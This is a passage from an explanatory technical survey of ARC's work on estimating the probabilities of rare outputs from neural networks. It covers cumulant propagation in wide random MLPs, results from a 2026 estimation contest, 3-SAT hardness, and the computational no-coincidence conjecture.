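3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it derives the answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from samples.

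The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The context prevents the advice from simply including the answer, because advice of limited length can't contain the answers for every possible context.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks any bias too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when the default estimate is 50%. If the difference comes from gates that share inputs, the advice can include that fact. If only the first 10 bits matter, the advice can include that, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

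The second case also shows why ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling. With time for just 512 runs, the estimator could check half the combinations and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 2.2 for random sampling.

A method that only matches sampling is of little use for rare outputs. If an output has a probability of $10^{-7}$ in every context and the budget is 65,536 runs, the inequality allows a typical error of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 12 times the probability, so even an estimate of 0 easily satisfies it. ARC expects that a mechanistic method that can match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure it can exploit. Low-probability estimation depends on this being true, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

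The principle would nearly cover more sophisticated samplers too. The whole ITGIS procedure, for example, can be treated as a new network whose random input is the series of random draws that ITGIS makes. Because ITGIS is unbiased, this network's average output is the probability to be estimated. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the principle then implies that there is a mechanistic estimate that takes about as long as one run of ITGIS and has no greater expected squared error. The argument has a gap, because each sampler and each budget counts as a new architecture and might need its own estimator. For a biased sampler such as MHIS, the principle would imply only a good estimate of the sampler's average answer, including its bias.

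Several difficulties remain even if the principle is true. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the full statement. The error bound is an average over contexts, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong in the one context where a network is dangerous. The principle also implies only that good advice exists, and a developer may not be able to find it.

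ARC proposes to solve the last problem by building the advice during training. A second algorithm would watch the training process and record structure as it forms, using about as much computation as training itself. ARC considers doubling the computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

The estimator would have to use this advice without checking it. Suppose a training process tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from the default. An algorithm that monitored the process could report that the weights are unusual, but it might be unable to give a short proof. If the estimator had to check such reports, ARC would allow it extra time in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, that means running a billion times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. ARC's first results are for networks with random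 weights, which need no advice because they have no learned structure.

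## Computing activation distributions layer by layer in random networks

ARC's first method to beat sampling estimates the average output of a randomly initialized network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate this average from the weights, without running the network on a single input. (Their first author is Wilson Wu. Gabriel Wu wrote the thesis and, with Hilton, the 2024 benchmark paper.)

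The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are much simpler than language models. Each layer multiplies a vector of $n$ numbers by an $n \times n$ matrix of weights, then applies an activation function $\phi$, usually the ReLU, to each number separately. With $L$ hidden layers, the output is

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\phi\left(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\left(W^{(1)}x\right)\cdots\right).$$

The quantity to estimate is the average of $M_\theta(X)$ when the $n$ coordinates of $X$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers.

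Wu and colleagues draw each weight once, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and give the network to the algorithm, which has to find each output's mean over inputs. Much of the theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. That would make this problem trivial, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so every output averages 0 over all networks. But in a particular wide network with one hidden layer, a typical output's mean over inputs is about 0.8 above or below 0.

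### One neuron

For a single neuron, an integral can replace sampling. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian input, the ReLU's output has mean

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

For a standard Gaussian input, the output of a ReLU has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and its square has mean $1/2$, so its variance is $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.341$. Estimating the mean by sampling, with a standard error of 1% of the mean, would take about 21,000 draws.

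Activation distributions are harder to compute in later layers because the inputs to those layers are neither exactly Gaussian nor independent. Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, a deduction-projection estimator that ARC introduced in 2022 for arithmetic circuits.

### Cumulants and matrix multiplication

Cumulant propagation describes the joint distribution of each layer's activations with a list of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all 0. The partition formula defines them through ordinary averages of products:

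$$\mathbb{E}[X_{i_1}\cdots X_{i_k}] = \sum_{\pi}\prod_{S \in \pi}\kappa[X_{i_s} : s \in S].$$

The sum runs over every way of dividing the $k$ factors into groups. Two factors can be together or apart, so $\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j] = \kappa[X_i,X_j] + \kappa[X_i]\kappa[X_j]$. For three copies of one variable there are five divisions, which give

$$\mathbb{E}[X^3] = \kappa_3 + 3\kappa_2\kappa_1 + \kappa_1^3.$$

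The ReLU output above has $\mathbb{E}[X^3] \approx 0.798$, so its third cumulant is $0.798 - 3(0.341)(0.399) - 0.399^3 \approx 0.326$. It is positive because the distribution has a long right tail.

Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way. If $Z = WX$, the means become $W\mu$, the covariance matrix becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$, and the third-order cumulants become

$$\kappa[Z_a, Z_b, Z_c] = \sum_{i,j,k} W_{ai}W_{bj}W_{ck}\,\kappa[X_i,X_j,X_k].$$

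The same pattern holds for every order, and this step adds no error of its own. It can take a lot of computation, since at width 256 there are $256^3 \approx 16.8$ million third-order entries.

The multiplication also brings the distribution closer to Gaussian. Each $Z_a$ sums $n$ terms with random signs, so most of their skewness cancels, and a typical third-order cumulant shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A description that uses only low-order cumulants can therefore be accurate in a wide network.

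### The activation function

The activation function is harder to handle because it isn't linear. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, which begin $\mathrm{He}_0 = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1 = z$ and $\mathrm{He}_2 = z^2 - 1$. For a standard Gaussian input, the expansion is

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{c_k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k(z), \qquad c_k = \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(z)].$$

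Stopping the expansion after degree $k$ gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error under the Gaussian. For the ReLU, the first four coefficients are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399 and 0. The algorithm rescales the expansion for each neuron to match the mean and variance of that neuron's input.

The coefficients convert the cumulants before the activation function into cumulants after it. In the simplest case, two neurons have jointly Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Their outputs have covariance

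$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{c_k^2}{k!}\,\rho^k = 0.25\rho + 0.080\rho^2 + 0.0066\rho^4 + \cdots$$

At width 256, the correlation between two different neurons in the first layer typically has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$, and the first term alone is within about 2% of the full sum. When the inputs aren't Gaussian, the general formula has further terms, which are products of Hermite coefficients and higher-order cumulants. The algorithm keeps only the terms that matter most at large width.

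### When the same neuron appears twice

The truncated series fails when the two neurons are the same. In that case $\rho = 1$ and the full series equals the neuron's variance, 0.341, but the first term alone gives 0.25. This is 27% too low, and increasing the width does not reduce the error.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of the activation function as well. The variance is $\mathbb{E}[\phi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\phi]^2$, and under the Gaussian approximation both averages are one-dimensional integrals with exact answers for the ReLU. Higher cumulants with a repeated neuron can be rewritten in the same way, for example

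$$\kappa[\phi_i, \phi_i, \phi_j] = \kappa[\phi_i^2, \phi_j] - 2\,\kappa[\phi_i]\,\kappa[\phi_i,\phi_j].$$

A related problem arises from cutting off the list of cumulants. Let $K$ be the highest order that the algorithm tracks in full. If $K$ is odd, the cumulants of order $K+1$ in which every neuron appears an even number of times are too large to ignore, so the algorithm tracks their sum as one extra number. At $K = 1$, for instance, it tracks the total variance of the layer along with the means. In a test without these two precautions, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

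### Truncation and factorization

With the precautions in place, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to $n^{K+1}$, most of it in the matrix multiplications.

For $K \ge 3$, a factorized version gives the same answer in time proportional to $n^K$ by using the special structure of the highest-order cumulants. For example, when an activation function creates third-order cumulants among three different neurons, the main new terms are products of two covariances, such as $\Sigma_{ij}\Sigma_{ik}$. A program can store the matrices in these products and multiply each one by the next layer's weights, without building the table of 16.8 million entries.

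Putting a width of 256 and 4 hidden layers into the leading terms of the published operation counts gives:

| $K$ | Error scales as | Operations, basic | Operations, factorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/n$ | $1.1 \times 10^{6}$ | same |
| 2 | $1/n^2$ | $4.8 \times 10^{8}$ | same |
| 3 | $1/n^3$ | $5.7 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 4 | $1/n^4$ | $9.3 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{12}$ |

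Factorization reduces computation by only a factor of about 5 here. The saving grows with width but shrinks with depth, because the factorized computation grows with the square of the number of layers. This is probably because each layer adds more matrices to carry forward. At width 256 and $K = 3$, the saving disappears at about 27 layers.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Each run takes time proportional to $n^2$, so the total time is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that the factorized algorithm reaches the same error in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$.

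The proof requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the width $n$ grows, and the activation function to be a polynomial, which the ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues believe that the result extends to other functions. The tolerance $\varepsilon^2$ must be at most about $1/n^2$, which at width 256 is roughly the accuracy of 65,536 sampled runs. For looser tolerances, they prove only that the basic algorithm matches sampling, up to a constant factor. The tolerance also can't shrink faster than every fixed power of $1/n$, because $K$ would then have to grow without limit.

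The guarantee is for the average over random networks. It doesn't rule out a large error on some unusual set of weights.

### Tests at realistic widths

The advantage is proven only for very wide networks, and constant factors could cancel it in narrower ones, so Wu and colleagues also ran experiments. They used ReLU networks with widths of 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and obtained reference values from $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples per network.

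At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, the gain was a factor of about 1,000, but with 8, the factorized versions did worse than sampling at $K = 4$. The methods also did poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

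Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, but this closed only part of the gap.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which the code performs inefficiently. The code also computes many symmetric entries more than once, and the published counts leave out this duplicated work. The gains therefore apply to a well-optimized implementation, which does not exist yet.

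### Tail probabilities

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input $z$ is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then $\Pr[z > 3]$, which the algorithm can estimate like any other average.

The Hermite expansion of the threshold shows where the estimate comes from. Let $a$ be the number of standard deviations between the mean of $z$ and 3, and let $\gamma$ be the skewness of $z$, which is its third cumulant divided by the cube of its standard deviation. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives the first term, and the third cumulant gives a correction:

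$$\Pr[z > 3] \approx \Phi(-a) + \frac{\gamma}{6}\,(a^2 - 1)\,\frac{e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

At $a = 4$ the Gaussian term is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. A skewness of only 0.1 adds $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$, which roughly doubles the estimate. A skewness of $-0.1$ would subtract the same amount and make the estimate slightly negative. The correction grows relative to the Gaussian term as $a$ increases, so a fixed number of cumulants isn't enough when $a$ is large.

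The test networks had width 256 and three ReLU layers before the threshold layer. Wu and colleagues ran the factorized algorithm at $K = 3$, used 205 random seeds in total, and grouped the true probabilities by powers of ten. A similar number of operations allowed $N = 5{,}695$ sampling runs, so $1/N$ was about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$.

At probabilities of about $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, 100 times lower than $1/N$, the algorithm's relative error (root mean square error divided by root mean square probability) was under 30%. Sampling has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, which is 1,000% at that probability. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to reduce its error to 30%.

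Wu and colleagues also compared three other estimates:

- A Gaussian fitted to sampled values of $z$, much like Gaussian Logit Difference.
- The same fit with a sampled third cumulant added.
- An estimate of 0 for everything, which has a relative error of exactly 100%.

For probabilities below $1/N$, cumulant propagation was the most accurate method, followed by the fit with a third cumulant, the Gaussian fit, a constant estimate of 0 and finally naive sampling. The Gaussian fit did about as well with a mean and variance from cumulant propagation as with sampled ones, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Adding a sampled third cumulant was still less accurate than full cumulant propagation, which indicates that it was better to calculate that cumulant from the weights than to sample it.

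Cumulant propagation continued to outperform the other methods until the probability fell to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$. At small enough probabilities, no method did significantly better than simply estimating 0.

This range overlaps with the language-model benchmark's, but the problem here is much easier. In a wide random network, the input to the threshold is nearly Gaussian and a few corrections improve the estimate a lot, whereas the final activations of the trained transformers were far from Gaussian.

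### Training on the estimates

The estimate from cumulant propagation is differentiable, so a developer can train a network to lower it. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers.

The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. For outputs $A$ and $B$, this is

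$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A] - \mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

so means and covariances are enough to calculate it. The algorithm treats the two networks as one larger network with a duplicated input, and estimates the loss at $K = 2$.

This "mechanistic distillation" worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar number of operations per step. One likely reason is that training makes the student's weights less random, which makes the estimate less accurate. Another is that the mechanistic estimate is biased, so its error can push the student in the same direction at every step, while errors from fresh random samples tend to cancel over many steps. ARC is interested in this kind of training as a way to make models avoid rare, dangerous behavior.

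### Depth and learned structure

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly follow this pattern in deeper networks. Each layer adds new errors, and later layers pass them on. At $K = 3$, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 8 and the factorized algorithm's compute by about 4. Drawing the same number of samples would take twice as much compute, with no increase in error. The algorithm's advantage over sampling at equal compute would therefore shrink by a factor of about 16. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the depth grows without limit.

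Trained networks are a bigger obstacle, because training can create relationships that don't appear in the low-order cumulants. Take three independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let a fourth be their product. Each sign has mean 0, and every covariance and third-order cumulant between different signs is 0, but the joint fourth-order cumulant is 1. An algorithm that tracked only the first three orders of cumulants would treat the four signs as independent, even though any three determine the fourth.

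ARC suspects that the advice for a trained network could specify which high-order cumulants to track, but it has not yet produced a method that does this. Transformers would also require rules for attention and for text inputs, whose distribution has no simple formula like the Gaussian's.

### A public contest in deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The program may use any method, including sampling. In its announcement, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

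Phase 1 was a hard test of how well estimation methods handle deep networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks had 32 layers and a width of 256, and the budget for each was $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ operations. That is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

The best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the entries on fresh networks when it announced Phase 2, so the public leaderboard was not the final ranking.

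The more detailed evidence comes from entrants' own write-ups, which are not peer-reviewed. Cipo, in *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, compared several methods on 30 networks of the Phase 1 size. Cipo's own method adds an approximate, compressed set of fourth-order cumulants to ARC's $K = 3$ algorithm. Converting the reported errors to multiples of the error of plain sampling at full budget gives:

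| Method | Error at layer 32 | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread sampling | 0.37 | 1 |
| Plain sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Cipo's modified cumulant method | 2.9 | 0.50 |
| ARC's factorized $K = 4$ | 5.7 | on the order of 100 |
| ARC's factorized $K = 3$ | 13 | 0.37 |

The gap would be narrower at equal compute, because plain sampling would be less accurate with a smaller budget. ARC's $K = 3$ algorithm would then have about 5 times the error of plain sampling, and Cipo's method about 1.5 times. Between layers 8 and 32, the error grew roughly as $L^{2.7}$ at $K = 3$ and $L^{4.1}$ at $K = 4$, close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4.

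*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), a report whose text Claude Opus 5 wrote, describes a method that combines formulas for the cumulants with learned corrections. It too was less accurate than sampling, with about four times the error of evenly spread sampling for the same number of operations. To find the source of the error, Pepper supplied the true third and fourth cumulants of every neuron to a simpler Gaussian version, which cut its error by a factor of 500. So the formula for a neuron's mean works well even at depth 32, and the hard part is calculating the cumulants that go into it. At layer 31, the median absolute skewness was 0.43.

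The leading entries made some use of the network's internals. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey that the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) prepared with help from a language model, describes samplers that skip neurons that never fire and choose their inputs by elaborate geometric designs. One of Cipo's higher-scoring entries used cumulants to estimate the activations at layer 9, then corrected the final answer using the difference between these estimates and the sampled activations. This cut the sampler's error by about 18%.

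The contest results are consistent with the theorems, which hold the depth fixed and let the width grow. But they show that ARC has not yet matched sampling on every random network, even though random networks were supposed to be the easy case. The contest scored only average activations, so it provides no evidence about how cumulant propagation and sampling compare on rare events at this depth.

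For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Entries close on October 17, 2026. In addition to the prizes for the best scores, a $20,000 prize will go to the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

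## Computational hardness and the no-coincidence conjecture

Someone who chooses a small network's weights, rather than drawing them at random, can encode a logic puzzle in them so that no known efficient method can estimate the network's output probability.

### A logic puzzle as a network

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has $n$ variables, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and a list of clauses, each of which rules out one combination of values for three of the variables. For example, the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" rules out $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$. A solution is an assignment of values to all the variables that breaks no clause.

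A ReLU network with two hidden layers can check an assignment. The first layer has one neuron per clause. For the clause above, the neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3),$$

which is 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. The second layer has a single neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - V)$, where $V$ is the number of broken clauses. The network therefore outputs 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. On uniformly random bits, it outputs 1 with probability

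$$p = \frac{\text{number of solutions}}{2^n}.$$

Deciding whether $p$ is above 0 is the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution. This problem is NP-complete, which means a method that always solved it quickly could be adapted to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Calculating $p$ exactly requires counting the solutions, which is #P-complete (the equivalent for counting problems) and probably even harder.

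### Additive and relative error

These results don't rule out estimating $p$ to within an additive error of 0.01, meaning that the estimate differs from $p$ by at most 0.01. With 10,000 random assignments, naive sampling has a standard error of at most 0.005, however many variables there are.

For rare outputs, relative error is the kind that matters, and it is also the hard kind to control. An estimate within a factor of two of $p$ has to be 0 when $p$ is 0 and positive when $p$ is positive. A fast method that achieved this on every network would solve 3-SAT, even if it were only accurate to within a factor of a million.

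The hardness results don't refute ARC's matching sampling principle, because that principle limits only the additive error. They also concern the worst case. If the usual beliefs about NP are right, any efficient method must fail on some networks, but it could still work on the ones people train.

### Good estimates where search is hopeless

For the SHA-256 model described earlier, the default estimate of $2^{-256}$ can be accurate even though nobody can find an input with a given hash. Suppose the input is 512 random bits and the hash behaves like a random function. The number of inputs that produce a given hash then has a mean of $2^{256}$ and a standard deviation of about $2^{128}$, so the default estimate is accurate to roughly one part in $10^{38}$.

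With only 40 random input bits, the same estimate would be correct only on average over targets, because the true probability would be 0 for nearly every target and at least $2^{-40}$ for the few that can occur.

Random 3-SAT formulas fall between these cases. Each clause rules out one of eight combinations, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. For 50 variables and 200 clauses, presuming that the clauses are independent gives

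$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{200} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-12}, \qquad 2^{50} \times 2.5 \times 10^{-12} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ solutions}.$$

Naive sampling with 65,536 assignments would find a solution about once in six million attempts. (Modern software can solve a formula this small, but the default takes just as little work for one with 5,000 variables.)

The figure of 2,800 is exact as an average over random formulas, but the number of solutions to a single formula can be far from it. Comparing pairs of assignments shows that the standard deviation of the number of solutions is between four and five times the mean. A minority of formulas with many solutions pulls up the average, so a typical formula has fewer solutions than the average.

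ARC has developed a more accurate method for random formulas. Its estimator processes one clause at a time, updating a polynomial that approximates which assignments satisfy every clause so far. If the polynomial is a constant, each clause multiplies it by 7/8, and the result is the default estimate. A polynomial of degree 1 can also reflect that a variable is more often 1 among the remaining assignments because it appears without a "not" in most of its clauses. ARC reports that the method is competitive with sampling, but this comparison again measures additive error.

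### Structure that makes the default wrong

The default for a formula depends only on how many variables and clauses the formula has, so anyone who chooses the clauses deliberately can make the default wrong in either direction.

The default estimate can be too high. Let 12 variables record which of four pigeons sit in which of three holes. Four clauses of three variables each require every pigeon to have a hole, and 18 clauses of two variables each forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. The default estimate is $2^{12} \times (7/8)^4 \times (3/4)^{18}$, or about 14 solutions, but there are none because four pigeons can't occupy three holes without sharing.

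Underestimates can be harder to spot. Suppose someone picks a secret assignment of 50 variables and draws random three-term clauses, keeping only those with exactly one or three terms true under that assignment, until they have 400. The default estimate is $7 \times 10^{-9}$ solutions, but the secret assignment is a solution, so the estimate of $p$ is at least 140 million times too low.

Simple statistics don't reveal the secret assignment, because under it each term is true half the time and any two terms in a clause are independent. But the number of true terms in each clause is always odd. Anyone who knows this can treat each clause as an equation modulo 2, and 400 such equations are enough to solve for 50 unknowns almost instantly.

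In both cases a sentence or two corrects the estimate, but it isn't known whether such a short explanation always exists. If a formula has a solution, the solution itself is short evidence that $p$ is above 0, and a program can check it quickly. If it has no solution, it isn't clear what short evidence could show that $p$ is 0. If every formula without a solution had a short, checkable proof that it has none, then NP would equal coNP (the class of problems for which "no" answers are easy to check), and most computer scientists doubt that too.

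### The conjecture

In 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a weaker claim in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The claim began with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. Most believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of $\pi$. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, Gowers would expect a reason. His general principle is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

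Mathematicians can know a reason for a pattern without having a proof of it. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand why this should be so, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Neyman stated a precise version using reversible circuits. Every gate in these circuits is a one-to-one function, so no two inputs give the same output. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

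For a random circuit, this would be an enormous coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the outputs are like random strings, each one ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of hits is $2^n$. The chance of none at all is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

The conjecture is that there is a program $V$, the verifier, which takes a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, runs in time polynomial in their size, and meets two conditions:

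- For every $C$ with property $P$, there is a $\pi$ of polynomial length that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

This is a small version of low-probability estimation. On random inputs that end in $n$ zeros, the default probability of a hit is $2^{-n}$, but if $P$ holds, the true probability is 0. At $n = 100$, no feasible number of samples could distinguish these two probabilities.

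The property has to be rare enough to outweigh the number of circuits. In an online discussion, Hilton noted that if 10 bits are enough to specify a case, and each case has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about 10 of the 1,024 cases will show it for no reason. Neyman suggested a specific kind of random circuit with $n^2$ layers of $n$ three-bit gates. Counting those circuits gives:

| $n$ | Expected hits per circuit | Chance of no hits | Number of circuits, at most |
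|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | $10^{-445}$ | $10^{7{,}848}$ |
| 17 | 131,072 | $10^{-56{,}924}$ | $10^{41{,}756}$ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $10^{-455{,}391}$ | $10^{69{,}612}$ |

At $n = 10$ there are so many circuits that some should have property $P$ by chance, but from $n = 17$ on, we should expect none to. Yet at every size, the circuit that flips every bit has property $P$, because an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. Under the conjecture, every circuit with property $P$ has some structure of this kind that can be described in a short string, though it may be far less obvious.

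Much larger circuits can have property $P$ by chance, but only if they have nearly $2^n$ gates. The verifier could then check $P$ without an explanation by trying all $2^{2n}$ inputs, which takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

Two earlier drafts of the conjecture failed. The first treated a circuit that outputs 1 on every input as a coincidence, but many kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant. A verifier could also test for this by trying a few random inputs. In the second, the coincidence was a circuit with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits that never outputs all zeros. A verifier couldn't detect this by sampling, but the random circuits were still too predictable. Reversible circuits avoid both the sampling problem and the predictability problem.

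If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property $P$, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see why, take any yes-or-no formula $F(x)$ and build a reversible circuit with three $n$-bit inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$. It leaves all three unchanged if $F(x) = 1$, and otherwise flips every bit of $z$. An input with $z = 0$ gives an output with $z = 0$ exactly when $F(x) = 1$, so the circuit has property $P$ if and only if $F$ has no solution. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" here, where it should have "unsatisfiable".)

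Some false acceptances are unavoidable even under the weaker condition. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ cases matter, and the expected number of hits is 1, so the chance of no hits is $1/e$, or about 37%. The circuits with no hits have property $P$ by luck, and the only explanation for it is that the first $n$ bits are unchanged. A verifier that accepts this explanation will also accept the 63% of such circuits that lack $P$. The 99% condition allows this because such circuits are a tiny share of all random circuits.

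### What its truth or falsity would mean

If the conjecture is true, the verifier would check heuristic arguments, much as other programs check proofs. An estimator could use it to replace a default estimate of $2^{-n}$ with 0 when there is good evidence that an output never occurs. A developer would want this when a model has been trained never to do something that an untrained network of the same kind would occasionally do by chance.

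The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice. It also concerns outputs that never occur, while the dangerous outputs are those that occur more often than the default. ARC acknowledges that some verifier might meet both conditions with advice that describes no structure.

If the conjecture is false, some circuits never produce the expected output and no short string explains why. ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

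Neither outcome is likely to be proved soon. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be derived from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could exclude the possibility that one circuit somewhere has property $P$ by luck. A refutation would be at least as hard as one of the most famous open problems in computer science. If NP were equal to coNP, every circuit with property $P$ would have a short proof of it, and an ordinary proof checker would serve as the verifier. So, as *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025) points out, refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. (Here P is the class of problems with fast solutions, not Neyman's property.)

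Exhibiting a circuit that has property $P$ for no reason wouldn't refute the conjecture either, because showing that it has the property would supply a reason. Neyman replied to a similar point that a refutation could be indirect. It might show that each verifier fails on at least one circuit with property $P$, without identifying that circuit.

### Evidence so far

ARC's research posts up to mid-2026 announce neither a proof nor a refutation. The available evidence concerns the conjecture's assumptions and its consequences.

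The property $P$ is rare. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite a proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent. Near-independence between pairs of outputs is enough to make the variance of the number of hits about $2^n$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of no hits is at most about $2^{-n}$. This bound is much weaker than $e^{-2^n}$, but it is below 1% for $n \ge 7$. Hilton had said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if $P$ turned out not to be rare.

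Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small circuits generated to have property $P$, the reason each circuit had $P$ was obvious from looking at it. This is weak support for the no-coincidence conjecture, since a small circuit has little room for structure that is hard to find.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the 99% may weaken the conjecture less than it seems to. A circuit $C$ is wrongly accepted if it has a hit and some $\pi$ that the verifier accepts. Both are easy to check, so a standard translation can turn $C$ into another circuit, $f(C)$, that has a hit exactly when $C$ is wrongly accepted. A stricter verifier requires advice for both $C$ and $f(C)$. If $C$ has property $P$, then so does $f(C)$, and both pass. If the original verifier wrongly accepts $C$, then $f(C)$ has a hit, and the stricter verifier may reject it.

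The post assumes that this second check catches at least some fixed share $\delta$ of the errors. After $m$ rounds, the share of circuits wrongly accepted is at most $1\% \times (1-\delta)^m$. At $\delta = 1/2$, ten rounds reduce it to about one in 100,000. But each round can raise the verifier's running time to a higher power, so adding rounds can't eliminate the errors entirely in polynomial time. The author leans toward thinking the conjecture false. The online notes *refuting NCP* lean the same way, expecting the principle to hold for many "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems but not in general.

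Work on cryptography suggests why explanations might exist but be impossible to find. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues study whether small random changes that preserve what a reversible circuit computes can hide how it works. If so, someone could take the circuit that flips every bit and scramble it this way until it looks random. The scrambled circuit would still have a short explanation, consisting of the original circuit and a list of the changes, but nobody could recover that explanation from the scrambled circuit alone.

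### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a conjecture about random neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about than circuits are. They first had to find networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and they found that this depends on the activation function. For two inputs whose values at one layer have correlation 0, the correlation at the next layer is

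$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

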